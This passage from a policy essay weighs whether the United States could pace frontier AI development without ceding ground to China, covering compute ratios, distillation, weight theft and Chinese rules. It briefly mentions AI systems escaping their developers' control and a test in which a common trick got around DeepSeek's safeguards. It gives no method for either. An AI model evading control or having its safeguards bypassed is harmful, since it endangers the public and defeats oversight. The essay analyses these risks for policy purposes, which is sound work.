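**relative research speed ≈ √(relative computing capacity)**

If research speed rises with the square root of capacity, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the capacity of a Chinese one could progress about 1.9 times as fast. It would need only 29% of its capacity to match the Chinese laboratory's speed. If it used 57% for research, twice as much capacity as the Chinese laboratory uses, it would still progress about 1.4 times as fast and could devote the remaining 43% to safety, security or serving customers.

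This bears directly on Amodei's rule that democracies may slow down only by the size of their lead. As a hypothetical example, suppose American laboratories would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese laboratories are six months of American progress behind. The Chinese then have 18 months of American progress to make, and how long that takes depends on how fast they work:

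| American research speed, compared with Chinese | China arrives after | Delay the United States can afford |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 34 months | 22 months |

Amodei wants an extra year or two. If China works as fast as the United States, his own rule allows only six months, and the rest would require China's agreement. If Parrack is right about how fast the two countries work, American companies could take nearly two years without that agreement.

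#### Testing the ninefold advantage

Other estimates also show a large gap, but they differ on its size. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* both put the American advantage at about ten to one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity and that all countries other than China and the United States have 10% combined. That leaves about 75% for the United States, or five times China's share. If the gap between individual laboratories were smaller by the same proportion, American research would be about 1.4 times as fast, as in the middle row of the table.

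The AI Futures Project also estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and that American export controls raise the price Chinese companies pay for computing by about 60%. If American companies pay roughly what Chinese companies would have paid without the controls, they bought about 6.4 times as much computing capacity as Chinese companies that year, which falls between the two ratios.

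The advantage could also shrink, depending partly on export controls and partly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The AI Futures Project expects each country's share to stay about the same through 2027, even if smuggling continues and Chinese production grows. In November Amodei backed three bills on chips and chip-making equipment, and according to Mowshowitz he answered the China objection partly by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back. If those measures fail, a slowdown becomes riskier each year. Pacing AI for one year is much safer in this respect than pacing it for ten.

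#### Why the gap has not grown

Parrack's figures are hard to reconcile with recent history. If American laboratories worked 1.9 times as fast, two years of research should have widened their lead by about 11 months, but it does not seem to have grown that much. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged American ones by "several months or more". The Stanford AI Index for 2026, which Qi cites, found that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had narrowed to 2.7%. Models with similar test scores can differ more on difficult work, but neither figure suggests that China is falling steadily behind.

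Parrack's estimate might describe the future better than the past, because computing capacity matters more once AI systems do much of the research. Another explanation is that Chinese developers copy American models. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies distil closed American models. Amodei assumes the same in proposing a crackdown, although Qi calls the distillation only "alleged". Both men have an interest in making this claim, since Bessent wants to keep the American lead and Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells models that rivals might copy.

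It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. If most of it does, the objection that China would gain from a slowdown is much weaker, because laboratories that catch up by copying would still have to make the next discoveries themselves. Racing ahead would not leave them behind either, because each new American model would give them something better to copy. If distillation plays only a small part, Chinese laboratories have more ability of their own, and a long American slowdown could let them take the lead.

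Bessent's remedy, more open American models, is hard to reconcile with his complaint, because anyone in China could download such a model and build on it without distilling it. The remedy makes more sense as a way to win customers from Qwen than to protect a technical lead.

The United States could lose its lead faster through theft than through distillation. Parrack warns that if spies can steal a model's weights or its developers' methods, the country may lose much of its advantage overnight, and that the leading laboratories are not on course to withstand a determined foreign government. He sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give the laboratories time to improve their security. That would help only if they used the time to do so, and they would probably need the government's help.

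#### What pacing would cost

Parrack argues that a slower pace might not delay American AI progress, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. But this is one company's experience, and nobody knows how many of those setbacks a slower pace would have prevented. It seems safer to assume that a slower pace does delay progress, though by less than its critics estimate.

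Parrack also argues that the United States could run more AI systems than China. The 2025 RAND commentary had compared AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on a country's computing capacity. On that view, even if Chinese models caught up completely, the United States could still run about nine times as many, and could put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. Parrack adds that the ratio would rise if both countries used equal amounts of capacity for research. For example, if China had one unit of capacity and used half for research, it would have half a unit left for other work. The United States would have nine units, use the same half unit for research, and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much as China.

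The 17-fold figure assumes that all American laboratories together spend only as much on research as China does. If four of them each matched China's entire effort, the ratio would be 14. Either ratio is a huge advantage, but only while the models are about equally good. Having more models is a poor defence if one very capable model can find a flaw in a computer network that no number of weaker models would find. Much American capacity also serves paying customers, some of them abroad, and the government could not easily redirect it in an emergency.

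These figures depend on what pacing means. Parrack means a cap on research spending while companies keep selling their models, so most of AI's current benefits would continue. A pause that also stopped companies from using AI would lose the numerical advantage he relies on.

### Whether China is less careful

American officials seldom defend the assumption that Chinese developers would take greater risks. Amodei does claim that projects linked to the Communist Party will run the risks that American companies are working to prevent. Chinese law is stricter in one respect. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before offering generative AI to the Chinese public, a requirement that the United States does not have.

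However, those rules mostly govern a model's output, including whether that output undermines the state. They also exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. The exemption covers the internal research that most worries Amodei, in which a laboratory uses its models to build better ones. A Chinese company could therefore comply and still take large risks with an unreleased system.

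Evidence about the developers themselves is less favourable to China, though it is more than a year old and comes from American organisations. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from the summer of 2025, gave an overall grade of C+ to Anthropic, C to OpenAI and F to both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer. The institute graded partly on what companies disclose, which may penalise Chinese firms for following local disclosure norms as well as for bad practice.

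These findings mostly concern misuse and provide little evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a system more readily than an American one. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he wrote that similar but less serious ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese developers protect their models less well against misuse, but not the assumption that American models are safe.

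The objection also depends on what China wants from AI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for manufacturing, health care and other industries. If so, an American slowdown at the frontier would not give them something they were seeking. But governments change their aims, as the Soviet Union secretly did around 1970, and DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal. Chan also noted that China's armed forces have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

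### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

Bauschard uses the language of school debating to call the argument from a Chinese lead to Chinese domination "an incomplete link chain". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A leading model is also not enough to produce drones, which require minerals, factories and trained engineers. Bauschard agrees that a specific gap could be serious, for example if China could mount cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or repair.

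He is probably right that a few months would seldom matter for ordinary uses of AI. A company that gets a better model six months earlier does not usually drive its competitors out of business. A few months could matter far more if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. A country with a six-month lead might then be ahead by what would once have been several years of progress, and it could try to use that advantage before it disappeared.

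Supporters of racing rely on that scenario, but it is also the one in which developers are most likely to lose control of AI. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape its makers' control when he writes about safety, but assuming that the state would control the same AI when he writes about China. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, and to be able to dominate democracies militarily if they keep it.

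The criticism applies better to Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, which takes for granted how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of an AI system. If a system escaped control, it would matter very little which country had built it. Suppose that hurrying gives the United States a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, and that pacing would halve this but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 15 percentage points. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is as bad as losing control should oppose pacing, since it adds 15 points of one risk to remove 10 of the other, but someone who thinks it half as bad should support pacing, since the 15 points would then count as 7.5.

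Racing also has a countervailing risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. They might see a large American lead as a sign that this was their last chance to act. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate, but the danger grows with the lead, so officials who want the largest possible lead ought to take it into account.

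### What governments and companies agreed

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

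Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The details were still unsettled in October, when Bessent was planning to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

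A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it works only if governments are willing to report embarrassing accidents, and Soviet leaders refused for years to report the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

None of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the American dialogue with China includes no commitment to slow down. An evaluator's findings might persuade a company to delay a model, but the accord is voluntary, so the decision remains the company's. The objection that China would gain therefore has little force against the accord or the hotline, because neither requires the United States to give up any of its lead. The accord promotes the first step of Amodei's plan, and the hotline is a small part of the third, but the limits on speed that gave the plan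 its name remain a proposal. OpenAI's delays in 2026 came from its own failures, not from any agreement to limit the pace of development.
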